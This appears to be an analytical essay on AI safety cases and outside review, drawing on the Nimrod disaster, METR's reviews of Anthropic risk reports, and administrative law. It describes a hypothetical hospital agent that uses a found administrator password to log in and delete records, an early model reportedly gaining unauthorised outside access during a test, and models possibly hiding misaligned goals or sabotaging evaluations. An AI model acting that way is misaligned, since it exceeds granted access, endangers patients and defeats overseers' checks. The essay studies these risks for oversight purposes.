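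In his 2009 review of the disaster, Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design decisions spread over about 20 years. The original designers ran a duct carrying very hot engine air close to fuel pipes. Around 1979, engineers added a cooling system that kept more of the ducting hot during flight. In 1989, the RAF made the mid-air refuelling equipment permanent, and refuelling this way could cause fuel to overflow. The fuel that burned probably came from such an overflow or from a leaking joint.

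The safety case, written between 2001 and 2005, should have exposed this combination. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. When BAE presented its work as finished in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were "unclassified", and many had only a vague recommendation for more work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives gave the project team the false impression that the job was complete. He also criticised the project team for poor oversight and QinetiQ for supporting work it had not checked properly.

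The safety case rated a fuel leak as "improbable", meaning that it might happen once or twice in the life of the fleet. This was one of its most important judgements, and the RAF already had evidence against it. The RAF's own board of inquiry found that Nimrods of this type had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year between 2000 and 2005. Comparing the rating with the maintenance records would have shown that it was wrong by a factor of many hundreds. A hot-air duct also burst on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004. Haddon-Cave thought that this should have been a warning, but people treated it as a separate fault and did not reconsider how fuel might reach a heat source.

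He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for over 30 years. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, 30 years without such an accident would, on its own, justify claiming only an even chance of another 30 without one. But people who took the aircraft's safety for granted treated the safety case, including its open hazards, as paperwork to be completed.

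The hazard list included the danger of fire in that bay, and the main failure was in acting on it. A reviewer of an AI developer's safety case should therefore check who closed each defeater, when, and on what evidence. If all of them were closed in the final week, the developer probably cared more about finishing the document than about the answers.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson of MIT, who developed the hazard-analysis method STPA, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to discount the rest. People whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for signs of safety and stop once they have found enough. Leveson wanted safety engineers to try to show how the system could kill people instead, because they would then search in different places.

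AI researchers have made similar complaints. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt objects to the "epistemic effects" of safety cases, and that Bowen and colleagues fear a developer will need only one compelling case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that both are criticising safety cases done badly. Engineers call a document that only rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues argue that a proper safety case guides the work throughout a system's life.

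That is a fair description of good practice, but it doesn't answer Leveson's point. If experienced companies and a government ministry could produce paper safety for an aircraft that people flew in, other organisations will do it too, and the wording of the task may be one of the reasons. The reply would be stronger if it included evidence that good practice is the usual result.

But asking people to search for hazards instead of arguing for safety does not guarantee a different result. The people working on the Nimrod carelessly carried out a hazard analysis, the kind of work Leveson recommends. An employee who expects a bonus on release day can also search for hazards half-heartedly. Haddon-Cave's proposal to replace safety cases with "risk cases" has the same limitation, and according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it.

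Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace the safety case, but that is no reason not to use both. Two documents with opposite aims would make it harder for a decision-maker to overlook unfavourable evidence, provided that different people write them and the author of the risk case loses nothing if it succeeds. The method of defeaters includes some of that opposition in a single document, and has the same weakness if the only people raising doubts are those who want them resolved.

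### Do safety cases work?

This dispute is hard to settle because we lack evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues note that such evidence is hard to produce because of the nature of risk. They also cite critics, including Leveson, who say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write or review.

The accidents that matter most are too rare for accident counts to show reliably whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry averages one disaster every 20 years, and safety cases would halve that rate. Over a century, it could expect five disasters without safety cases and two or three with them. But even if safety cases did nothing, the industry would have about a one in eight chance of seeing two or fewer. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases together with other reforms. After Piper Alpha, the North Sea got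 a new regulator as well as safety cases, so nobody can say which of them caused a later improvement.

Practitioners' favourable view of safety cases is some evidence for them, because practitioners see the faults that a safety case uncovers before anyone gets hurt. The evidence is weak, though, because people who have spent years writing safety cases may be subject to the bias that Leveson describes.

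A more practical experiment would measure how well safety cases help reviewers find mistakes. Researchers could plant known faults in the evidence about a system, give some reviewers a safety case and others an ordinary technical report on the same evidence, and count the faults each group finds. A third group could get a safety case with a list of defeaters. This would test the main reason for expecting safety cases to save lives, but it would not show whether they do.

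Because of the uncertainty, an AI developer's safety case can provide evidence that a model is safe only through its contents, including how the developer handled unfavorable findings.

### Two runs in 500

Suppose an outside team tests the hypothetical developer's agent in a simulated hospital, and the agent takes unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 runs. The developer might publish this response:

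"We thank the team for its valuable work. Both actions took place in an artificial environment, caused no harm and affected only 0.4% of runs. We have since improved the agent's training, and we remain confident that the risk is negligible."

Every sentence may be true, but they don't answer the finding. The developer's own tests were artificial too, and the actions caused no harm because the patients were imaginary. If real tasks resemble the team's runs, a 0.4% rate across 10 million tasks a year would mean 40,000 unauthorised actions. The true rate is uncertain because there were only two cases, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.05% to 1.4%, or 5,000 to 140,000 actions a year.

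An unauthorised action is not necessarily a severe incident. But the developer has claimed fewer than one severe incident per 100,000 years. At 40,000 unauthorised actions a year, that can only be true if fewer than one in 4 billion of them is a severe incident, and the developer would need a very good reason to believe that.

The developer cannot claim that the improved training worked until someone has tested it. Repeating the 500 runs and finding no unauthorised actions would be weak evidence, because that would happen about one time in seven even if the rate were still 0.4%. The developer would need about 750 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 0.4%. These would have to be new runs, because an agent trained on the two failures may have learned to avoid only those.

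The developer should also ask why it had not found the problem itself. Suppose its own 30,000 test tasks showed no unauthorised actions. Even at the lowest plausible rate, 0.05%, it should have seen about 15, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 3 million. Luck can't explain the difference, so either the two sets of tests differed in some important way or the developer's grader failed to detect unauthorised actions.

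After investigating, the developer might record the finding like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 runs by an outside team |
| What happened | The agent, which had permission only to read some records, found an administrator's password in a settings file and logged in with it. In one run it then deleted 14 records |
| Parts of the safety case affected | The sub-claim that the agent can't delete records, and the assumption that only ten tasks a year are dangerous |
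| Why our own tests missed it | None of our 30,000 tasks contained a password the agent could find, so they are no evidence about this behaviour |
| Repair | The hospital's database now rejects every delete command from the agent, whichever login it uses. We check each hospital for stored passwords before connecting the agent |
| Retest | In 3,000 new runs by the same team, the agent used a password it had found in 9. It tried to delete records in 4 of those, and the database rejected every attempt |
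| Remaining risk | Our check may miss a password, and the agent could then read or alter records without permission. The head of hospital products has not accepted this risk, and the entry stays open |
| The outside team's view | It agrees that the repair stops deletions. It thinks altered records could be as dangerous as deleted ones |
| Effect on the top-level claim | Withdrawn. We no longer claim a risk below 1 in 100,000 per year, and we do not call the risk negligible |

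The entry accepts the outside team's finding because it was correct. In the retest, the agent still used passwords it found in about 0.3% of runs, and the protection against deletions came entirely from the database. The repair is useful even though the agent's behaviour has barely changed, because an engineer can check the database much more thoroughly than anyone can check the agent's intentions.

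The last row follows from the developer's own warning that the risk could be as high as 1 in 100 per year if its ten-task assumption was wrong. That assumption has now failed. Until the developer has dealt with altered records as well as deleted ones, it should give its board a figure of 1 in 100 per year.

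## Outside review and how far to trust the developer's judgement

An outside team's tests are the only reason the hypothetical developer learned that its agent uses passwords it finds. The team also thinks altered hospital records could be as dangerous as deleted ones. If the head of hospital products disagrees, somebody has to decide whose judgement to follow.

A regulator makes the final decision on safety at British nuclear sites and oil platforms, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, lists who can veto a big advance in capabilities at Anthropic: two of its executives, its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Under the same policy, the company publishes regular risk reports, similar in purpose to safety cases, and will "work towards" having outsiders review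 them. The Trust may also request an outside review, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

A reviewer who can't block a release can still tell readers whether the developer's reasons for it are sound. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published five reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Did METR think the risk was low? | Did Anthropic's reasons show it? |
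|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | Yes, very low | Mostly |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | Yes, "very low but not negligible" | Partly, but several subclaims were weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | The report and some non-public material | Yes, very low | No |
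| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | The internal version of the report only | Yes, low | METR questioned the method |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | A private version of the report, internal data, staff interviews | Yes, low | The public report understated how much research was speeding up |

### What METR objected to

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded each major claim on whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

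METR's main objection was to the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing the reasoning down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. It still considered this unlikely, because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had since improved its report.

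When a review improves a report, it becomes harder to see how good the developer's own work was. In March 2026, METR addressed this by publishing separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 report. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the February version, which is the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, gives the reviewers' own view of this claim as "Uncertain". They thought the model could probably tell that many test scenarios were artificial, and they knew of misaligned behaviour, none of it severe, that the tests had missed. They also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit on the model's ability to work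 alone was a small survey of its own staff.

Some of what METR learned never appeared in Anthropic's report. The company had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and found it significantly better at this than earlier models. It then told METR privately that the experiments had problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Both reactions make sense, because the error overstated the model's ability but still showed that Anthropic's experiments could be flawed.

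METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, those weeks alone would justify only a 50% chance of going equally long again without one.

The value of a clean record also depends on somebody looking for incidents. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January 2026, during a hacking test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and missed this one. It found the relevant set of transcripts in August, while assembling material to share with METR. METR's remark was about public use, so the incident doesn't contradict it, but the incident had already happened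 when METR wrote its review, and nobody knew. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### Right answer, inadequate reasons

The May 2026 review was harsher. It covered a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic again relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no" and overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

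METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

METR assessed both whether the risk was very low and whether Anthropic had shown that it was. A reviewer can answer yes to the first question and no to the second, just as a judge might know from her own experience that an agency's conclusion is right and still send the decision back because the agency hadn't justified it.

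Suppose METR would be 40% confident in the conclusion after reading the report and 95% confident after adding its own tests. Readers who don't have those tests can reach 95% only by trusting METR. METR also ran the tests after the release, so they can't have been a reason for releasing the model. And if Anthropic uses the same kind of survey for a more capable model, METR won't yet have months of experience with that model to fill the gaps. The May review is therefore reassuring about Opus 4.6 but raises concerns about how Anthropic assessed it.

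A developer asks readers to accept its claim because of the reasons in its safety case. If a reviewer supplied the reasons that actually support the claim, the developer should add them to the case and credit the reviewer by name, rather than quote only the reviewer's agreement. Someone who only wants to know whether to worry about Opus 4.6 may reasonably not mind a badly argued case, since any harm would come from the model rather than the document.

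### Five agreements

The October 2026 review had much less access than the one a year earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from the internal version of the August report. In that report, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). Zvi's heading on METR's verdict says that METR questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

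METR has therefore agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict all five times. The less likely METR would be to agree with a wrong verdict, the more reassuring this is.

Suppose a reader is 90% confident that a model's risk is low, and an outside reviewer would agree with the developer in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If the reviewer would also agree in 80% of cases where the risk is not low, the reviewer's agreement should raise the reader's confidence only to about 91%. If the reviewer would agree in just 20% of cases where the risk is not low, it should raise the reader's confidence to about 98%.

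METR's objections suggest that it doesn't automatically approve Anthropic's conclusions. It said it would probably have rejected one conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and it declined to endorse the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide its goals. But nobody has yet seen it reject Anthropic's overall verdict, so its willingness to do so is untested.

### Claude as a reviewer

Anthropic also asked its own model, Claude, to review its misalignment assessment. The review takes up about two pages of the misalignment section in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. The assessment includes the claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about.

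Claude's approval would provide almost no evidence for those claims. A model with a hidden misalignment would have a motive to approve a report that says it has none. Relying on its approval would break the rule that a rebuttal can't use evidence the defeater casts doubt on. Claude also isn't independent in the ordinary sense, since Anthropic trained it and may have passed on its own blind spots.

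Criticism from Claude is more useful, because readers can check a criticism without trusting whoever made it. If Claude points out that a conclusion doesn't follow from a table, anyone can look at the table. But a deceptive model could list many small faults and leave out the serious one, so readers should treat its list as a supplement to a human review.

Anthropic could test Claude as a reviewer by planting mistakes in a safety case, including some that make Claude look safer than the evidence allows. If Claude caught nine out of ten arithmetic errors but only two out of ten errors that flattered it, that result would matter more than anything in its review, because it would suggest that Claude tends to miss mistakes in its own favor.

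### Does METR contradict Anthropic on speed?

On 5 November 2026, METR published its fifth review and a broader study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks on the study and had "unprecedented access to internal data".

METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by the company's own index of benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that figure very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

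According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. This does not necessarily conflict with METR's figure of 1.9, which compares the present with the past, while Anthropic compared research with and without AI.

METR's central figures imply a rough answer to Anthropic's question. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9 and the acceleration is 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, so without AI the pace would be about 1.18. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives about 1.6, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement. The same calculation at the top of METR's interval gives about 2.1, which is inconsistent with it. Both results are probably too low, because staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period. Faster research doesn't necessarily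 produce proportionally faster improvement in models.

The dates also differ, since the August report covered models up to 15 July and METR's estimate is for October. Anthropic raised its estimates in between. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi cites the documentation for Opus 5.5, which gives a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and for Haiku 5.5, which gives about 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

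The numbers don't clearly conflict, but METR criticised the August report directly. It had seen both the public and private versions, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing in a passage quoted by Zvi that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looks to have been crossed already.

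Two of Anthropic's other claims also sound more dramatic than METR's findings. Anthropic has said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, while METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Both can be true if Claude mostly leads less important tasks or works under supervision. Staff using the most capable internal model also report being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these self-reports as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

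It is hard to say whether Anthropic's financial interest favors a low or a high estimate of acceleration. A low estimate helps the company argue that it has not crossed a safety threshold, but a high one might please investors, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that same month. Readers who know only that a developer has a financial interest therefore can't tell whether to adjust a given figure up or down.

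### What readers may not see

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the reviewers' conclusions about risk. The conclusions remained, along with a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

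Earlier redactions had been far smaller. In October 2025, Anthropic removed technical details about its training methods and marked each removal, and METR judged the removals justified on balance. In March 2026, Anthropic made five redactions and labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside.

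Anthropic can also withhold information by leaving it out of the report, which readers can't detect by looking for redactions. The February report on automated research had no redactions of the usual kind, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) relied partly on non-public evidence. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave such material out.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the November redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is better than most defences of secrecy, because publishing the information really could worsen the risk METR is worried about. But Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also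 decided what to remove, and METR says the public must now rely on Anthropic's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

METR had an important protection in its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any of METR's findings depended on them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR similarly told readers that, except where it said otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In November, it had to tell them that some was. Without the right to disclose this, readers couldn't tell which situation applied.

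Anthropic could also show the full 100 pages to a government institute, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for dangerous test details. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would help even if everyone trusted METR completely.

### An assumption of zero release

Readers who can't see the evidence have to decide how far to defer to people who can. Courts face the same choice, and American courts have often deferred heavily. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, accounted for radioactive waste when it licensed power plants. The NRC had drawn up a table of standard environmental effects so that it didn't have to study the same questions for every plant. It assumed that a permanent underground store, once sealed,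 would release nothing, though nobody had built one.

The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down, but the Supreme Court reinstated it without dissent. Justice O'Connor emphasised that the NRC had disclosed the uncertainties and judged them too small to affect the licence of any one plant. The table had a limited purpose, and other figures in it were deliberately pessimistic, such as the assumption that all the volatile radioactive material in the fuel would escape before the store was sealed. She also wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when it reviews an agency's scientific predictions within its special expertise.

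The Court found that the NRC could reasonably assume, for a limited purpose, that the store would release nothing, after explaining what might be wrong with that assumption. It did not find that the assumption was true, and nobody has yet been able to test it in practice.

The hypothetical developer made a similar assumption when it treated all but ten of its 10 million yearly tasks as harmless. It disclosed a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong, much as the NRC disclosed its doubts. But the NRC's assumption was one line in a table of cautious estimates, while almost the whole of the developer's claim depended on its assumption, and nothing else in the calculation was pessimistic enough to make up for an error. O'Connor's reasoning would therefore protect the developer much less than it protected the NRC.

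The Court strengthened this kind of deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, had approved the line after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the study for giving too little attention to the oil wells the railway would encourage and the refineries that would process the oil.

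The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five justices that courts should defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and depth of its study of a project's effects, as long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He complained that aggressive judicial review had delayed projects and driven up their costs. A court need not cancel an approval because of a flawed study unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better one. Three other justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

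### Should anyone defer to a developer?

The best reasons for deferring to a developer resemble the Court's. Anthropic's researchers know more about Claude than METR can learn in 11 weeks, and many of their judgements concern questions at the limits of current knowledge. Outsiders can always ask for another test, and if each request delayed a release, people might wait a long time for useful medical or security tools. Reviewers also have some reason to be modest about their own judgement. METR changed its view of what might slow AI progress over the next 12 months several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in its final view that nothing important would.

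But in both cases the Court deferred to a public agency, not to Baltimore Gas and Electric, which wanted its plants licensed, or to the coalition that wanted the railway. If expertise were the only reason for deference, judges would have deferred to the companies too. An AI developer that assesses its own model and then releases it is in the electricity company's position.

The business judgement rule is a weak precedent for deferring to a developer on safety. Under this rule, American judges rarely second-guess directors whose decisions lose money for shareholders. But directors lose most of that protection if they stand to gain personally from the decision, and they may then have to prove that a deal was fair. The rule also concerns losses to shareholders, who, unlike patients in a hospital that uses the agent, chose to take the risk and can sell their shares.

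A developer with a financial interest can still be right and have useful knowledge, so how much weight its judgement deserves depends on the question. Its engineers are usually the best witnesses on how the model was trained or what a strange log entry means, and they have little to gain from a false answer. They have much more to gain from a false answer about whether a test result is good enough for release, so they should show their reasoning and let someone else check it. Their view of what "negligible" or "severe incident" means deserves no special weight. Similarly, American courts stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of statutes in 2024, but still often defer to them on facts and policy.

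A developer's interest in the outcome does not by itself disqualify its judgement. If it did, readers would have to discount a developer's warnings, such as Anthropic's decision to raise its misalignment rating to "low", as well as its reassurances. A statement against its author's interests is usually more credible than one that serves them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, mentions an eleven-month safeguard failure that the company disclosed in the report. A reader can reasonably give that admission more weight than the company's reassurances.

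### Who chooses the reviewer

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews, but it accepts access to models and free use of them for its research and engineering. A bigger concern is that it needs the companies' permission to do the reviews. Anthropic invited METR to carry out the November study and could invite someone else next time. When METR agreed to the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the entire review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR reported that the company's feedback changed none of its conclusions. The veto right still matters because readers would not normally hear about a review that a company had blocked.

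Independence doesn't guarantee care either. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, supported work it had not properly checked. A reader should therefore look for evidence of checking, such as the questions a reviewer asked and the documents it saw. METR usually reports these, which makes its reviews easier to weigh than a bare statement that an "independent expert" approved the model. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, by contrast, were independent largely because they had so little contact with the company, which also meant they didn't know what evidence they had missed.

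Evaluators who work inside the company might avoid some of that trade-off. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable organisation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic has since begun to bring in such evaluators. The November study was done under an earlier arrangement, as McCandlish pointed out, so it does not show how well the new one works. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they had lacked the access Anthropic has since announced, and that they expect different terms in future.

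An embedded evaluator could see the evidence before anyone selects what goes into a report. If one had been reading test transcripts in January 2026, the break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 might have come to light that month instead of in August. An embedded evaluator could also compare what staff say to each other with what the company publishes, and object before a release.

Embedded evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers every day may start to share their assumptions or hesitate to embarrass them. The NRC, which stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants, limits how long each may stay at one site. Its inspectors also work for a regulator that can shut the plant down. An embedded evaluator has no such power unless the company or a legislature grants it, and the company can withdraw any power it granted.

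The terms on which evaluators work therefore matter more than where they work. A developer should let somebody else, such as an independent trust or a regulator, choose the evaluators and appoint them for a fixed period that the developer can't cut short. The evaluators should be free to publish a verdict without the developer's consent, even if some of the evidence has to stay secret. If the developer dismisses them or denies them a document, they should be able to say so publicly.

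### Altered records

Different people are best placed to answer different questions in the hypothetical developer's dispute about altered records. The developer's engineers can explain which records the agent could reach with a stolen password, but the outside team should test their answer. Neither group knows how often an altered allergy record would harm a patient before a nurse noticed. Nobody has asked the hospitals' doctors, who know more about that.

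The head of hospital products has a sales target, so the developer should not let her accept the risk alone. The board can make the decision, but it also has an interest in releasing the agent, so it should see the outside team's estimate in the team's own words. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a severe incident from altered records at 1 in 10,000 per year and the outside team puts it at 1 in 500. The board doesn't have to adopt the higher figure, but if it releases the agent, it should publish both figures and explain why it prefers its own. Each hospital can then decide which figure to believe before it connects the agent to its records.

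## The record of the decision and how long it stays valid

Suppose the hypothetical developer's board releases the agent because it prefers its own estimate of the risk from altered records, 1 in 10,000 per year, to the outside team's 1 in 500. A year later, an altered allergy record kills a patient, and an investigator asks why the board chose the lower figure. If the board wrote down its reasons when it made the decision, she can compare them with what it knew then. Reasons written after the death would be the best defense of the decision that anyone could find, and might not be the ones the board acted on.

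### Reasons supplied afterwards

The American rule that an agency must stand by its original reasons comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought some of its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, and claimed to be applying a rule that courts had already established. The Supreme Court found no such rule. The SEC also argued that its experience justified the order, but it had not relied on that at the time, so the Court sent the case back. The SEC then reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

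*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. In 2017, the department's acting head ended the programme because the Attorney General considered it unlawful. After a trial judge found this explanation too thin, her successor left the decision in place and wrote a memorandum adding policy reasons. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for five justices that the department could either explain its original reason more fully or make a new decision for new reasons. It had not made a new decision, so the Supreme Court disregarded the new reasons and found the original one inadequate.

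*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) notes that, according to the Court, this rule keeps agencies accountable and spares their challengers from having to respond to changing justifications. Justice Kavanaugh objected in dissent that the rule should stop lawyers from inventing arguments in court but still let the head of a department explain its policy. Roberts replied that the problem was the timing of the explanation, regardless of who gave it.

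Suppose the developer releases its agent on 1 March and finishes the safety case on 1 June. By June, hospitals depend on the agent, and the people writing the case don't want to conclude that the release was a mistake. They also know that there were no severe incidents in the first three months, which the board could not have known in March. METR relied on similar evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, but told readers it had done so.

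The developer has two honest options. It can publish the reasons the board had in March, even if they were weak, and add dated explanations of them. Or it can make a new decision in June about whether to keep the agent on the market, and be willing to withdraw it. The June safety case may justify keeping the agent in hospitals, but it can't show that the board was right to release it in March.

Kavanaugh's objection is stronger here than it was in court. A patient treated in June needs to know whether the agent is safe now, so a good safety case that arrives late is much better for her than none. But anyone deciding whether to trust the developer's next release should know that the developer released this one before finishing the safety case.

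A developer can make revisions to its safety case easier to see by publishing every version with a list of the changes, as METR did with its two reviews of Anthropic's February section on automated research.

### What a reader should be able to do

A developer writes a safety case about a system. Brandes is interested in a different document, which decision-makers write about their decision. The hypothetical developer's board needs both, because even a perfect safety case would not explain why the board preferred one estimate to another.

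Brandes sets two conditions for a sufficient record. It has to be true, and it has to support four uses by someone who can see nothing else except the evidence it refers to. He derives ten questions from these uses. Leaving any question unanswered would make at least one use impossible. The table groups the answers by use and applies them to the agent.

| Use | What the reader needs | Example for the agent |
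|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision | What the board had to decide, why it was in dispute, the evidence, who decided and by what rule | Both estimates, and the reason for preferring 1 in 10,000 |
| Bound it | Where and how long the approval holds, what it does not establish, and what must stay true | It covers 40 hospitals for six months, does not cover pharmacies, and lapses if a database accepts a delete command |
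| Re-derive it | The inputs, the rule, and the steps that nobody can repeat | An analyst can repeat the arithmetic, but not a doctor's judgement of how often nurses notice errors |
| Challenge it | The grounds for an objection and where to send it | A hospital that finds altered records can write to the board, which must answer within 14 days |

Bounds are important because people read more into organisations' words than was meant. Brandes's examples include reading "accepted" as "true" and "released" as "cleared for any use". A hospital might likewise take "approved by the board" to mean that the agent is safe for any task.

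Brandes then examined how much of this can be checked by software. He wrote three fictional records, about a disputed label in a dataset, permission to publish an image, and a change to a clinical trial's registration. He made 164 copies of these records, each with one defect. A standard format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section, but none of the other 113, which included copies with blank answers. Three further checks caught the rest. Brandes acknowledges that the checks were bound to catch the defects, since he designed both.

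Brandes's false record is more informative. In the original, three people had split two to one over a label, and a model had sided with the minority. Brandes rewrote the record so that everyone agreed. It passed all four checks, and even a careful reader would have found nothing wrong without comparing it with the log of the software in which people had entered their votes. Checking the record alone can't solve this, because a false record can have exactly the same form as a true one.

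Another of his records truthfully described a decision in which someone had misapplied a rule. It also passed every check, but this time a reader who applied the rule to the listed evidence would get a different answer and discover the mistake. Full records of a board's reasoning are therefore worth having because they make its errors easier to find, though some boards may avoid them for the same reason.

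The study has serious limits. One person wrote the format, the records and the defects, and nobody tested whether readers can use such a record better than an ordinary one. Brandes showed that these faults can pass format checks, but not how common they are. His only real material was 25 statements that online platforms submitted to an EU database to explain why they had restricted content or accounts. In 18 of them, the platform did not explain in its own text why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled in a required field with the French word for "empty". A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades.

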